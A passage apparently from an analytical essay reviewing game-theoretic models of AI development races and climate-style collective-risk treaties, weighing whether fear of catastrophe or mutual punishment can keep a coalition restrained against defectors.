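Adding competitors usually increases the danger in an older and better-known model, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In this model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to the others, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. The number e measures the teams' enmity, so at e = 1 a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

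If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, a team that cuts safety by a small amount d raises its chance of winning by d/μ, however many teams there are. But the cut is dangerous only if that team wins, which happens with probability 1/n. Each team is therefore more willing to take the risk when there are more teams, and in equilibrium they all choose s = μ/(en), or complete safety if that exceeds 1.

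The table gives the chance of disaster for μ = 2 and e = 1.

| What each team knows | 2 teams | 5 teams | 10 teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| No one's capability | 0% | 60% | 80% |
| Its own capability only | 33% | 67% | 82% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 82% |

Teams that know only their own capability cut corners on safety if they are weak, so the winner is dangerous only when all the teams are weak. When everyone's capability is public, a strong team also cuts corners if another is close behind. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that knowing rivals' progress can be harmful, although public knowledge is sometimes safer than private knowledge when there is less enmity between teams.

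In one case, adding teams lowers the risk. If teams know only their own capability, and capability matters much more than cutting corners, having more teams makes a weak winner less likely. With μ = 10 and e = 1, the chance of disaster falls from 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five.

Armstrong and colleagues reach a different result from Polborn mainly because they assume that only the winner's safety matters. In their model, a team that loses escapes the consequences of its own carelessness, and each team loses more often in a larger field. In Polborn's model, all players deploy what they have built, so the loosest design endangers everyone even if its owner loses. Polborn's result reverses if only the winner's looseness counts. The left side of the condition then rises from 0.5 with two players to 0.9 with ten, for the same prize and decisiveness as before.

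Polborn's model applies to rivals who use their technologies side by side, and Armstrong and colleagues' model applies to a race that ends with the first success. Neither model adds up the risks of separate accidents. In a model that did, ten fairly careful defectors could be more dangerous than two reckless ones.

Polborn later helped build a model of the second kind. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. When more firms compete, the industry puts a larger share of its resources into speed, which makes the result more dangerous. If there are more than a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm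 than good. UChicago Harris (2026), summarizing the research, explains that a catastrophe would harm a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. For the same reason, a firm that can convincingly commit to going slowly should lead its rivals to slow down too.

The prospect of a worse catastrophe may not deter firms. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that a larger shared loss widens the range of conditions in which firms rush to deploy a technology they expect to leave them worse off. Liability that falls only on the firm responsible can still deter deployment, because a firm can avoid that liability by holding back.

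### Knowledge and pledges when the danger is small

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a winning team that took no precautions is certain to cause a disaster. If the chance of disaster were only 0.1% and no team knew any team's capability, two teams with e = 1 would take full precautions only if μ were at least 2,000, compared with 2 in the original model. At this lower risk, if μ were 2, two teams would take no precautions unless losing were at most a thousandth as bad as a disaster.

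When the danger is this small, the result about information also reverses, and knowing everyone's capability makes disaster less likely. With two teams, μ = 2 and e = 1, the teams take no precautions if they know nothing or only their own capability, so the chance of disaster is 0.1%. If they know everyone's capability, the leader can see how much of its lead it can give up for safety, and the chance falls to about 0.04%. The argument that ignorance is safer therefore depends on a large danger, and a coalition facing a small one has less reason to fear that openness will raise the risk.

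Sharing the prize could also reduce the risk. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) extends the same model with a pledge that the winner will give part of its profits to good causes. Losing then matters less, so the teams compete less fiercely. Suppose each team considers such a donation 20% as bad as a disaster, with μ, e and the number of teams unchanged. When everyone's capability is public, pledging half the prize reduces the chance of disaster from 42% to about 25%.

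But if carelessness can cause only a 0.1% risk, pledging half the prize would not change the teams' precautions, because they would still care far more about winning than about the danger. They would have to pledge about 99.9% of the prize before it made a difference. The pledge also takes effect only if every competitor signs, so a single holdout could block it.

### Rivals who fall behind

A coalition that gives up a useful technology may fall behind, which may tempt its members to gamble. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that learn more about a technology over time. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or, if it knows enough, deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy safely. Each state's payoff is −1 if there is a disaster, −e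 if it loses, and 0 if it wins.

A laggard deploys a crude version of its system early if losing would be very bad for it and the crude version has a reasonable chance of success, because the leader might otherwise win first. It waits if it is very far behind or would not much mind losing. If it caught up, it could get the same performance more safely, so closing the gap would reduce the risk to everyone. The leader may also deploy early, partly to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster.

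Two states that are level with each other but short of full knowledge can both wait if e (how bad losing is compared with a disaster) multiplied by the chance that the weaker version ends the race is at most twice that version's risk of disaster. The factor of two comes from each state having an even chance of winning if both wait. If the weaker version has a 50% chance of ending the race and a 1% risk of disaster, they can wait as long as losing is at most 4% as bad as a disaster. Here too, a smaller risk makes waiting harder. At a 0.1% risk, losing must be at most 0.4% as bad.

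*Safety Not Guaranteed* also describes risk compensation, in which making a technology safer encourages states to use it. In one example with e = 0.3, a laggard holds back if its most powerful version has an 18% risk of disaster but deploys it if the risk is 16%. A small improvement in safety can therefore raise the total danger. Once the risk is low enough that both states always deploy the most powerful version they have, further improvements only reduce the danger. A technology with a 0.1% risk would usually be in that range, so a coalition could share safety research with defectors without encouraging them to deploy anything they weren't already deploying.

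This game has many periods, but the states' choices depend only on what each state currently knows, so the states cannot punish past behaviour. The objection to Polborn's single round therefore applies here too.

### What rivals know about one another

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the best score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. In their model, the odds of winning depend on the difference in scores multiplied by m, which measures how decisive a lead is. At m = 0, each state is equally likely to win and both take full precautions. As m rises, the danger usually rises, because skimping on precautions is more likely to decide the race.

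Revealing rivals' capabilities can calm a race if those capabilities are far apart or intensify it if they are close. In one example, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when m is above about 6. At that value, a lead equal to a tenth of the full range of safety gives a state about a 65% chance of winning. This helps explain why Armstrong and colleagues, whose model left out luck, were more worried about openness.

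Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the pattern with four historical cases:

- **A large gap that is uncertain.** In the late 1950s, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about his missile production, and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built quickly and by 1961 had 40 long-range missiles to the Soviet Union's 4.
- **A small gap that is public.** After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, the United States sped up its own satellite programme and launched one four months later.
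- **A small gap that is hidden.** South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons by 1990 without setting off a race.
- **A large gap that is public.** Most states without nuclear weapons, including some that could build them, have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty instead of racing.

There is only one case for each combination, so these histories illustrate the model more than they test it. South Africa's rivals may have had other reasons not to race, and the missile case involves a false belief as well as a secret. Building missiles quickly also differs from accepting a higher chance of a shared disaster, which none of the four cases measures.

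Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's tests are dangerous too. The larger the loser's share of the total risk, the less each state spends on safety, because its own precautions protect it less and its rival benefits from them without contributing. A coalition that expects to win a race by being careful would still be exposed to the risk from the losers' tests.

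## The case that shared danger makes restraint self-interested

An actor that would die in the catastrophe has a reason to hold back even without a treaty. In most of the race models above, that reason was too weak because one actor's restraint did little to reduce the danger or left the prize to a rival. It is much stronger when one actor's choice can determine whether the catastrophe happens.

### A danger with a known edge

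In *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, Barrett (2013) models N countries that can each cut emissions. A country that cuts q units pays cq²/2. Each unit that any country cuts slows gradual warming, which is worth b to every country. If total cuts fall short of a known threshold, a climate catastrophe costs each country a further X.

In one of his examples, there are 20 countries, b and c are both 1, and the threshold is 600 units, so the countries just avoid the catastrophe if each cuts 30. A country that backs out would cut only 1 unit, the amount worth cutting for gradual warming alone. It would save 449.5 in costs and lose 29 from faster warming, a net gain of 420.5, but it would also cause the catastrophe. If X is above 420.5, no country wants to back out.

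Inadequate cuts can also be a stable outcome. If the other countries cut only 1 unit each, making up the difference would not be worthwhile for one country alone, so it cuts 1 unit too. This is an assurance game, and a treaty can secure restraint by assuring each country that the others will do their part. The treaty needs no penalties because the prospect of catastrophe already deters countries from defecting.

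If X is between 50 and 420.5, avoiding the catastrophe is still best for the group, but the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Barrett finds that no self-enforcing treaty can resolve it in this example.

The same thing happens when countries know only that the threshold lies somewhere in a wide range, because an extra unit of cuts then makes catastrophe slightly less likely instead of preventing it outright. All 20 countries share that benefit, but only the country making the cuts pays for them. Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be matters much less in the model, because risk-neutral countries can use the expected value of X.

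### What players did in the laboratory

In 2008, Manfred Milinski and colleagues tested a game of this kind with groups of six students. Each student had €40 and, in each of ten rounds, could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund without talking to the others. If the fund reached €120, they kept whatever they had left. Otherwise, each had a 90% chance of losing it all. Paying equal shares would leave each player with €20, compared with an expected €4 if nobody paid, yet only five of the ten groups reached the target. When the chance of loss was 50%, one group in ten succeeded, and at 10% none did. Failure made sense at 10%, since a player who paid nothing could expect to keep €36.

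Barrett blames the failures at 90% on the ban on communication and works out a treaty that would have prevented them. Under the treaty, if one player left, the other five would contribute €84 between them. The leaver could then pay the missing €36 and keep €4, or pay nothing and take a gamble also worth €4 on average. Staying in is worth €20, so nobody would leave.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, divided 400 students into groups of ten. Each player could buy ten chips for the common pool at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip in the pool paid all ten players €0.05. If the pool fell short of the threshold, each player lost a further sum (€15 in the basic version). Players could communicate before buying by proposing a group target and pledging their own contributions, but neither was binding.

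| What the players knew | Groups that avoided catastrophe | Average chips in the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 150, loss of €15 | 8 of 10 | 151 |
| Threshold of 150, loss between €10 and €20 | 10 of 10 | 156 |
| Threshold between 100 and 200, loss of €15 | 0 of 10 | 77 |
| Threshold between 100 and 200, loss between €10 and €20 | 0 of 10 | 80 |

When the threshold was known, 98% of players contributed at least as much as they had pledged. When the threshold was uncertain but the size of the loss was known, 82% contributed less than they had pledged. The payoffs explain the difference. Under the uncertain threshold, each additional chip between 100 and 200 reduced the chance of catastrophe by 1 percentage point. The chip cost its buyer €1 and was worth €2 to the group, but only €0.20 to the buyer (€0.15 from the lower risk plus the usual €0.05).

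In both failures with a known threshold, one player broke a pledge and everyone lost, including that player. A known threshold makes defection unprofitable, but it also means that one player's miscalculation can make the whole group lose.

The finding that uncertainty about the size of the loss does no harm is also limited, because the experiment included no possible loss that was too small to matter. A player who dropped out of a group contributing 15 chips each would save €5.25 on balance, so even the smallest possible loss, €10, made staying in worthwhile.

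Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, asked how much uncertainty about the threshold it takes to ruin cooperation. In their model, avoiding catastrophe is an equilibrium only if

X ≥ (k − b) × (width of the range),

where k is the cost of an expensive chip. With the same prices and a loss of €15, the range can be at most 15.8 chips wide. If the threshold lies between 145 and 155, one more chip cuts the risk by 10 points and is worth €1.55 to its buyer. If it lies between 140 and 160, the chip is worth only €0.80.

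The students behaved much as the model predicts. With the narrower range, four of the ten groups made sure they would avoid catastrophe, and the other six gave themselves at least a 30% chance of avoiding it. When the range was only ten chips wider, no group avoided catastrophe.

Other experiments had similar results. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* reports that every group succeeded when it knew the threshold, and that uncertainty did the most damage when players also did not know the odds. People deciding about a new technology will usually know neither the threshold nor the odds. Still, *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that an uncertain threshold produces more cooperation than no threshold.

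Publicity does not seem to repair the damage. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* describes a later game in which Barrett and Dannenberg had players review one another's pledges. They set higher targets and pledged more, but contributed hardly more than before.

All these players were risking small sums, so the experiments are weak evidence of how governments would behave if their survival were at stake. They are better evidence of how the structure of the problem affects cooperation, since similar students playing for the same money cooperated or didn't depending on how much one chip changed the odds.

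### How steep the drop has to be

A sharp threshold is an extreme case. In *Which risk scenarios can drive the emergence of costly cooperation?*, Hagel, Abou Chakra and colleagues (2016) work out what happens when the risk falls more gradually as people contribute.

Suppose each of d players starts with the same sum, and the chance that they all lose what they have left falls linearly from 100% if nobody contributes to zero if everybody contributes everything. The group does best if each player gives half, which leaves a 50% risk. In equilibrium, each player gives only 1/(d + 1) of their money, which is a third with two players and an eleventh with ten. Ten players would therefore face a 91% risk.

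If the risk starts below 100%, they contribute less. By the same method, ten players contribute nothing unless the starting risk is above about 91%.

Restraint can hold even if the risk falls gradually as contributions rise, rather than all at once. With five players and one S-shaped risk curve, each player contributes 44% of their money in equilibrium, while 72% would be best for the group. When the curve is twice as steep, the figures are 63% and 64%. Hagel and colleagues find that restraint depends on how steeply the risk falls compared with the number of players.

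### Populations that learn from success

Barrett's countries calculate what to do, while actors in the evolutionary version copy whoever is doing well, as the teams did in Han and colleagues' race. But in this version, a disaster can make caution the successful choice.

In *Risk of collective failure provides an escape from the tragedy of the commons*, Santos and Pacheco (2011) model groups of N actors drawn from a large population. Contributors give up a fraction c of what they have. If a group has fewer than M contributors, all its members lose what they have left with probability r.

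In a group of six that needs three contributors, a contribution makes a difference only if exactly two of the other five contribute, and the chance of that is at most about 35%. With c at 10%, contributing can therefore be in a member's interest only if 0.35 × r is greater than 0.1, which requires a risk of at least 29%.

Above that level, cooperation needs a critical mass. If disaster is certain when a group fails, contributors die out if they start below about 12% of the population, but otherwise they settle at about 74%. At a risk of 50%, they must start at about 20% or more, and they settle at 63%. They never make up the whole population, because defecting is safe once most groups have more contributors than they need.

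In small populations, chance can push the number of contributors past the critical mass. This happens often in simulations with 50 actors who sometimes make mistakes, and when the risk is high, contributors are in the majority most of the time, however many there were at the start.

Small groups also do better, because each member's contribution is more likely to determine whether the group reaches its target. If half the members must contribute and c is still 10%, groups of four can sustain cooperation at a risk of about 23%, whereas groups of 48 need a risk of about 86%. Santos and Pacheco suggest that several regional climate agreements might work better than one world summit. That advice doesn't carry over easily to a risk shared by every region, because the model assumes that a group that reaches its target is safe whatever the other groups do. People in a region that gave up a dangerous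 technology could still die in a catastrophe that began elsewhere.

At a risk of 0.1%, the groups of six would contribute only if it cost them less than about 0.035% of what they had.

In *Coevolutionary dynamics of cooperation, risk, and cost in collective risk games*, Wang, Hua and colleagues (2026) let the risk and the cost of contributing change as well. Both rise when defectors are common, and the cost also rises with the risk. The worst state, in which nobody contributes and the risk and cost are at their highest, is always stable, because a lone contributor would bear the full cost without getting its group to the target.

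Better outcomes can also be stable if enough actors contribute at the start and the risk and cost are favourable enough. But none of the stable states is free of risk. If the risk falls far enough, contributing stops being worthwhile, defectors multiply and the risk rises again. In some of the numerical examples, groups of eight need five contributors, each actor starts with 2 units and the lowest possible cost is 0.1. Contributors can then persist only if failure carries a risk of at least 17%. A coalition that relied on fear alone would have the same problem, because its success would reduce the fear.

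### Four worlds for two rivals

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) applies the argument to superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms people in nearly all economically relevant work. Two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, each choose whether to race or pause. If the winner raced, there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe that ruins both states, but there is no such risk if the winner paused. A safe win is worth 1, and C is the harm from the catastrophe on the same scale.

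The result depends on C, on how far ahead the frontrunner is, on how much the winner gains over the loser, and on how uncertain the technology is. There are four possible worlds:

- In Safe Harmony, both states pause because the catastrophe would be so costly.
- In Preemption, both race, since each fears losing more than it fears the catastrophe.
- In Trust, the two states are in an assurance game.
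- In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races.

According to the formulas, two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest with little technological uncertainty both race if the catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, they are in the world of Trust, and above that each pauses whatever the other does. Doubling the uncertainty lowers these boundaries to about 0.8 and 2.2, because racing then does less to improve a state's chance of winning.

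Subversion is the closest of the four to a coalition with a defector. Suppose the frontrunner would have an 88% chance of winning if both states paused. If C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the frontrunner pauses even when the laggard races. The laggard races because this raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. The overall chance of catastrophe is then about 6%. If C is above 3.6, the laggard pauses too.

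However, the frontrunner can pause largely because it will probably win anyway. In this model, "pausing" means developing the technology slowly and carefully, and one of the two states always wins. A coalition that gave up the technology altogether would also give up the prize, so its members would need a stronger reason to hold back.

The 15% is the total risk over the course of the AI race. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys of AI researchers, including one in which between 38% and 51% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome such as human extinction. A yearly risk of 0.1% would take about 162 years to add up to 15%.

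The table applies the formulas to a one-time risk of 0.1%. It shows how large the harm from a catastrophe must be, as a multiple of the benefit of a safe win, before an evenly matched state will pause.

| Risk if a racing state wins | If the rival pauses | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.1%, with a proportionally smaller gain in speed | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.1%, with the original gain in speed | 387 | 1,738 |

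The middle row follows the model as written, in which a state gains speed only by giving up safety. A state that gives up almost no safety therefore gains almost no speed, and racing against a paused rival would raise its chance of winning from 50% to 50.25%. This assumption suits a technology that is dangerous only because its developers hurry. The bottom row is more realistic if the technology is very useful and slightly dangerous however carefully people build it. In that case, only a state that dreads the catastrophe hundreds of times more than it wants to win will hold back.

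Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, which would move the world towards a stable pause. Their evidence includes a 2023 open letter with more than 30,000 signatures, opinion polls, and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's Bletchley Park summit that year. These are signs of concern, but a government gives up very little by signing a declaration, and none of this evidence shows how large an advantage it would sacrifice.

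### Whether racing is worth it even for the winner

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that racing is in nobody's interest, including the likely winner's. They begin with an ordinary prisoner's dilemma in which each side gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one side races, it gets 4 and its rival gets 0.

They then lower the payoff from a mutual race to 1. A race increases several separate risks, including loss of control, misuse and nuclear war, and solving the technical problem of AI control would remove only some of them. A race also leaves less time for laws and institutions to adapt. Much safety research tests whether a system is dangerous, and the results are of little use to a developer under too much competitive pressure to stop.

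Next, they lower the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 3, because being first may not bring lasting dominance. A small lead might not secure military control, and rivals could steal the leading system or sabotage the project.

With these changes, a side that expects its rival to hold back gets 3 whether it races or not, so mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium, though a fragile one. A side whose rival races still gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back, so any doubt about the rival makes racing the better choice. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend the numbers only as a ranking, and they suggest that extinction might be much worse than domination by a rival. If extinction were bad enough, and if one side's restraint made it much less likely, holding back could be better even when the rival races.

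Their main reply is that no rival is certain to race and racing makes a rival more likely to race too. They take no position on what a country should do if its rival will race no matter what. A coalition facing a committed defector is in nearly that situation, though its members can still influence one another.

### What a small steady risk changes

If each defector adds 0.1 percentage points to the yearly risk, there is no threshold to stay below. The tenth defector adds about as much danger as the first, and no member's restraint is decisive. Research might locate a climate threshold precisely enough to give countries reason to stay on the safe side of it, but it cannot create a threshold where risk accumulates with each defector.

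Even knowing the threshold exactly would not be enough to secure restraint if crossing it were only slightly dangerous. In Barrett and Dannenberg's basic game, a player who dropped out saved €5.25 but lost €15 because the group then missed its target. If missing the target had carried only a 0.1% chance of that loss, the loss would have had to be at least €5,250 to keep players in.

In both cases, as in the example of ten actors, restraint is self-interested if the defector's own expected loss is at least as large as the gain from defecting. Survival must therefore be worth at least 1,000 times the yearly gain if the risk is 0.1% a year, but only about 7 times the yearly gain if the risk is 15%.

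Putting this in terms of income makes it easier to judge. Suppose an actor has a steady income and discounts the future at a rate d, so that at 2% it values next year's income about 2% less than this year's. Defecting raises its income by a share g for as long as it survives and adds p to the yearly risk. If other sources already pose a yearly risk of h, the actor compares 1/(d + h) with (1 + g)/(d + h + p), and it holds back if

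g < p/(d + h).

The table gives the largest rise in income that an actor would turn down if there were no other risk.

| Yearly risk added by defecting | Discount rate of 5% | Discount rate of 2% | Discount rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 5% | 10% |
| 1% | 20% | 50% | 100% |
| 15% | 300% | 750% | 1,500% |

An actor with a discount rate of 2% would refuse a technology that made it eight times as rich if the technology carried a 15% yearly risk of catastrophe. If the yearly risk were 0.1%, the actor would accept a technology that made it 6% richer. If ten such actors could each add a 0.1% risk, any gain between 5% and 50% would tempt each of them to defect, although they would all be better off if none did than if all did.

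Permanently faster growth is harder to resist than a one-off rise in income. An actor offered it gains by defecting whenever the added yearly growth is larger than the added yearly risk. In the earlier growth example, the defectors grew 2 percentage points a year faster than the coalition, so only a yearly risk of more than 2% would deter them.

In these sums, survival is worth only the income it brings. A government might value its people's lives far more highly, and a rich country has less use for extra income than a poor one, so some actors would refuse larger gains than those in the table. Short political horizons have the opposite effect. For a leader who considers only a four-year term, a yearly risk of 0.1% adds up to a 0.4% chance of catastrophe, compared with 48% for a yearly risk of 15%.

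The danger that others create can also weaken an actor's restraint, because it leaves less of a future to protect. With a discount rate of 2%, an actor that could gain 4% by defecting would not defect first. But if six others had already defected, each adding 0.1% to the yearly risk, the gain needed to make defection worthwhile would fall to about 3.8%, and the actor would join them. So the ten actors are in an assurance game when the gain is between about 3.4% and 5%, even without a threshold, and a treaty without penalties could hold them together.

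Actors that stand to gain more than 5% would defect anyway. If a technology is worth 3% to most countries and 10% to a few, fear of catastrophe will restrain the majority but not the few. Ten defectors would add 1% to the yearly risk and lower the gain at which others would defect to about 3.3%. The majority would still abstain, because their 3% gain is slightly below that limit.

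## The case that members can police one another

If fear of the catastrophe restrains most actors but not the few with the most to gain, the majority can still make defection less attractive to those few. Because the actors deal with one another year after year, a defector can expect retaliation later. Whether this keeps order without a ruler depends on how much the retaliation would hurt and whether the others would carry it out.

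### How next year restrains this one

The best-known result about repeated games, in which the same players play the same game again and again, is the folk theorem. If players care enough about the future, almost any outcome that gives each of them more than it could secure alone can be an equilibrium, including full cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma.

Suppose the ten actors agree that everyone abstains until somebody defects, after which everyone defects forever. Compared with what it gets when everyone defects, each actor gets 5.5 units more a year if everyone abstains and 9 more if it alone defects. A defector therefore gains 3.5 units this year and loses 5.5 in every later year. If a unit next year is worth a fraction δ of a unit this year, the later losses are worth 5.5δ/(1 − δ), and they outweigh the gain if δ is more than 3.5/9, or about 39%.

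Most governments and companies would pass that test, since even a 5% discount rate means next year counts about 95% as much as this year. But a smaller risk makes the test harder to pass, because defecting becomes more tempting and a general collapse less frightening. If each defector added 0.05% to the yearly risk instead of 0.1%, next year would have to count 89% as much as this year.

The calculation also assumes that the others notice the defection and can still hurt the defector a year later. In a race that ends with the first success, they may have no chance to retaliate by then. A defector whose economy grows 2 percentage points a year faster than the coalition's becomes harder to punish over time.

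The folk theorem allows bad outcomes as well as good ones. However patient the ten actors are, defecting every year remains an equilibrium, because no actor gains by abstaining alone. Barrett (1997) points out in *A Theory of International Cooperation* that a single round of the game cannot explain how countries ever cooperate, and that repeating it leaves unexplained why they sometimes don't.

### A threat that nobody would carry out

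After one actor defects, the other nine still get 4.5 units each if they go on abstaining. If they carry out the threat, they get nothing, and the yearly risk rises from 0.1% to 1%. Once the collapse had begun, no actor would reverse course alone, but all ten would gain by agreeing to call it off, so a defector that foresees such an agreement has little to fear from the threat.

Barrett argues that because countries can always renegotiate, a threat is credible only if the countries that must carry it out would not prefer, as a group, to abandon it. He therefore considers a milder strategy called Getting Even. A member that cheats for a year must show restraint the next year while the other members defect, and then everyone returns to restraint.

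In his model, a country that abstains pays a cost c and receives d for each country that abstains, including itself. A country that defects receives b for each country that abstains. Full cooperation among N countries survives renegotiation only if

N ≤ (b + c)/d.

In the example, b and d are 1 and c is 4.5, so the limit is five actors. If five abstain and the other five defect, each coalition member gets 0.5. When one member cheats, the other four get 1 each by punishing it and 0.5 each by forgiving it, so they punish. With six members, forgiving would give the other five 1.5 each and punishing would still give them 1 each, so they would forgive.

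The same logic explains why a coalition of five can pass the economists' test of stability. If one member left, the remaining four would get −0.5 each by continuing, so they would give up, and the leaver would end up with nothing instead of 0.5. No outsider wants to join either, because it gets 5 units outside and would get 1.5 as the sixth member. The five outsiders keep using the technology, and the chance of catastrophe over a century is about 39%, compared with 63% if all ten used it.

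The table keeps the risk at 0.1% for each defector and varies the gain from defecting.

| Yearly gain from defecting | Benefit to each actor if all ten abstain | Largest coalition that holds |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 8.5 | 2 |
| 4.5 | 5.5 | 5 |
| 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |

Barrett concludes that a treaty can secure full cooperation among the world's 200 or so countries only when the total gains are small. When restraint is very valuable, the remaining members of a broken coalition would rather continue restraining themselves without the defector than punish it.

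Changing the risk has a similar effect. With the gain fixed at 4.5 units, only three actors can sustain a coalition if each defector adds a 0.2% yearly risk of catastrophe. All ten can if each defector adds 0.048%, but then each actor is only 0.3 units better off than if all ten defected. So a large coalition is possible even when the risk is small, though it may accomplish very little.

A coalition would gain little if its members always kept their promises. The legal scholars Abram and Antonia Chayes argued that states usually comply with treaties without being threatened. The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied that states comply because they sign treaties that require little of them. Barrett assumes that every country keeps any treaty it signs, yet the limit in the ten-actor example is still five. Countries can still refuse to sign, and a threat strong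 enough to stop members from leaving would also stop them from cheating.

Real people do not seem to follow this logic closely. Helland and Hovi (2004), in *The Theory of Full International Cooperation*, had 40 students play a contribution game in groups of five or ten. A contribution cost its giver 6, 12 or 21 units of experimental currency and paid every member of the group 3. After each round, there was a 90% chance of another round. If Barrett is right, more students should contribute when contributing costs more.

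Players contributed less often as the cost rose. In groups of five, the share of decisions to contribute fell from 42.7% at the lowest cost to 17.1% at the middle cost. In groups of ten, it fell from 49.5% at the lowest cost to 33.0% at the middle cost and 22.7% at the highest. The pattern persisted after the experimenters explained the theory and named the players who were supposed to contribute.

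The version with groups of ten and a cost of 12 is close to the ten-actor example. An actor that abstains gives up 4.5 times what it gets back, and a student who contributed gave up four times what they got back. Barrett's theory predicts that half the students would contribute, but only about a third did. The students could not talk, which probably made cooperation harder, and they were playing for small sums. Even so, the experiment does not support the hope that a large sacrifice will hold a larger coalition together.

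### Punishments that somebody would want to carry out

The limit of five depends on all the other members punishing together. Suppose instead the ten actors agree that if one cheats, four named members may use the technology for one year while the offender and the other five abstain.

The four punishers get 6 units each that year, compared with 5.5 under universal restraint, so they want to carry out the punishment. The offender gains 3.5 in the year it cheats and loses 4 in the year of penance. This loss deters it if it values a unit next year at 87.5% or more of a unit this year, a discount rate of about 14% or less. The yearly risk rises to 0.4% for one year, then returns to zero.

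Economists call such an agreement weakly renegotiation-proof, because cancelling the punishment would always leave someone worse off. *Renegotiation-Proof Climate Agreements with Full Participation* (2009) shows that in a simple climate model, countries that are patient enough can sustain a fully efficient treaty of this type with everyone taking part, even when they can choose any level of emissions.

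Barrett had already considered letting only some members punish, and rejected it because the bystanders lose. In the example, the five bystanders get 1.5 units each during the punishment instead of 5.5. Together, the nine actors who did not cheat lose 18 units, so they could compensate the four punishers for holding back and still be better off. Whether a coalition of ten can hold therefore depends on whether the bystanders could block a punishment the treaty had already authorised. A treaty that required every member's consent to cancel a penalty would make blocking harder.

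Punishing a defector by using the technology for a year also has practical problems. Members would have to keep the means to deploy it at short notice, and they might not stop when the year ended.

*Self-enforcing strategies to deter free-riding in the climate change mitigation game* (Heitzig, Lessmann and Zou, 2011) describes a scheme that avoids the increase in danger. A country that falls short one year must do more the next year, and the others may do correspondingly less. Its new obligation is its normal target plus a multiple of the difference between its shortfall and the average shortfall.

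For example, suppose ten countries must each cut 100 units of emissions and one cuts only 90. The average shortfall is 1. If the multiple is 2, the offender must cut 118 units next year and the others 98 each. The total is still 1,000. The other countries have no reason to waive the penalty, because it reduces the cuts they must make. The Kyoto Protocol added 1.3 times a country's shortfall to its next target without reducing anyone else's. Heitzig and colleagues object that the total then exceeds what is best for the group, which gives everyone a reason to waive the penalty.

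Their scheme needs public records of what each country did and contributions that members can increase. A country that has already given up a technology completely cannot abstain any further. The scheme would suit a coalition that allowed each member a small amount of use, or one whose members all paid for safety research.

Members can also invest in advance to make cheating less tempting. The economist Bård Harstad and colleagues find that countries in a self-enforcing climate treaty should invest more in green technology, and less in adapting to climate change, than would otherwise be efficient. When countries cannot monitor one another perfectly, these investments reduce the need for long and costly punishments. A coalition member that built a safe substitute for the dangerous technology would likewise have less to gain by defecting. If the substitute cut that gain from 4.5 to 3 units,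 the penalty needed to deter defection would fall from just over 3.5 units a year to just over 2.

### When catastrophe ends the game

The folk theorem assumes that the game continues, but a catastrophe could end it. Heijnen and Dam (2018), in *Catastrophe and Cooperation*, model countries that spend money to make a permanent climate catastrophe less likely. After the catastrophe, spending is pointless and no country can punish another. Heijnen and Dam show that the folk theorem no longer applies, so even very patient countries may be unable to sustain the outcome that is best for the group.

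No country can give next year more weight than its chance of surviving until then. If the risk of catastrophe is 60% a year, next year counts at most 40% as much as this year, however much the country cares about the future.

In their numerical example, five countries would lose between 5% and 20% of their output in a catastrophe. Without any spending, the risk is 90% per period. The countries reduce it to 14.9% if each looks after itself, and to 7.4% if they maximise their joint welfare. On average, cooperation postpones the catastrophe from about the seventh period to between the thirteenth and fourteenth.

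Heijnen and Dam find that more patience can reduce what countries agree to spend. In their model, catastrophe is inevitable and spending only delays it. An extremely patient country values this delay less than a moderately impatient one does, because it gives most weight to the endless time after the catastrophe, which the spending does not improve.

Differences between the countries add to the problem. By the model's formulas, if the five countries were perfectly patient, they would maximize their joint welfare by each spending about 6.2% of output. But the least exposed country would lose only 5% in the catastrophe, so it would rather let the catastrophe happen than spend that much, and no threat from the others could persuade it to.

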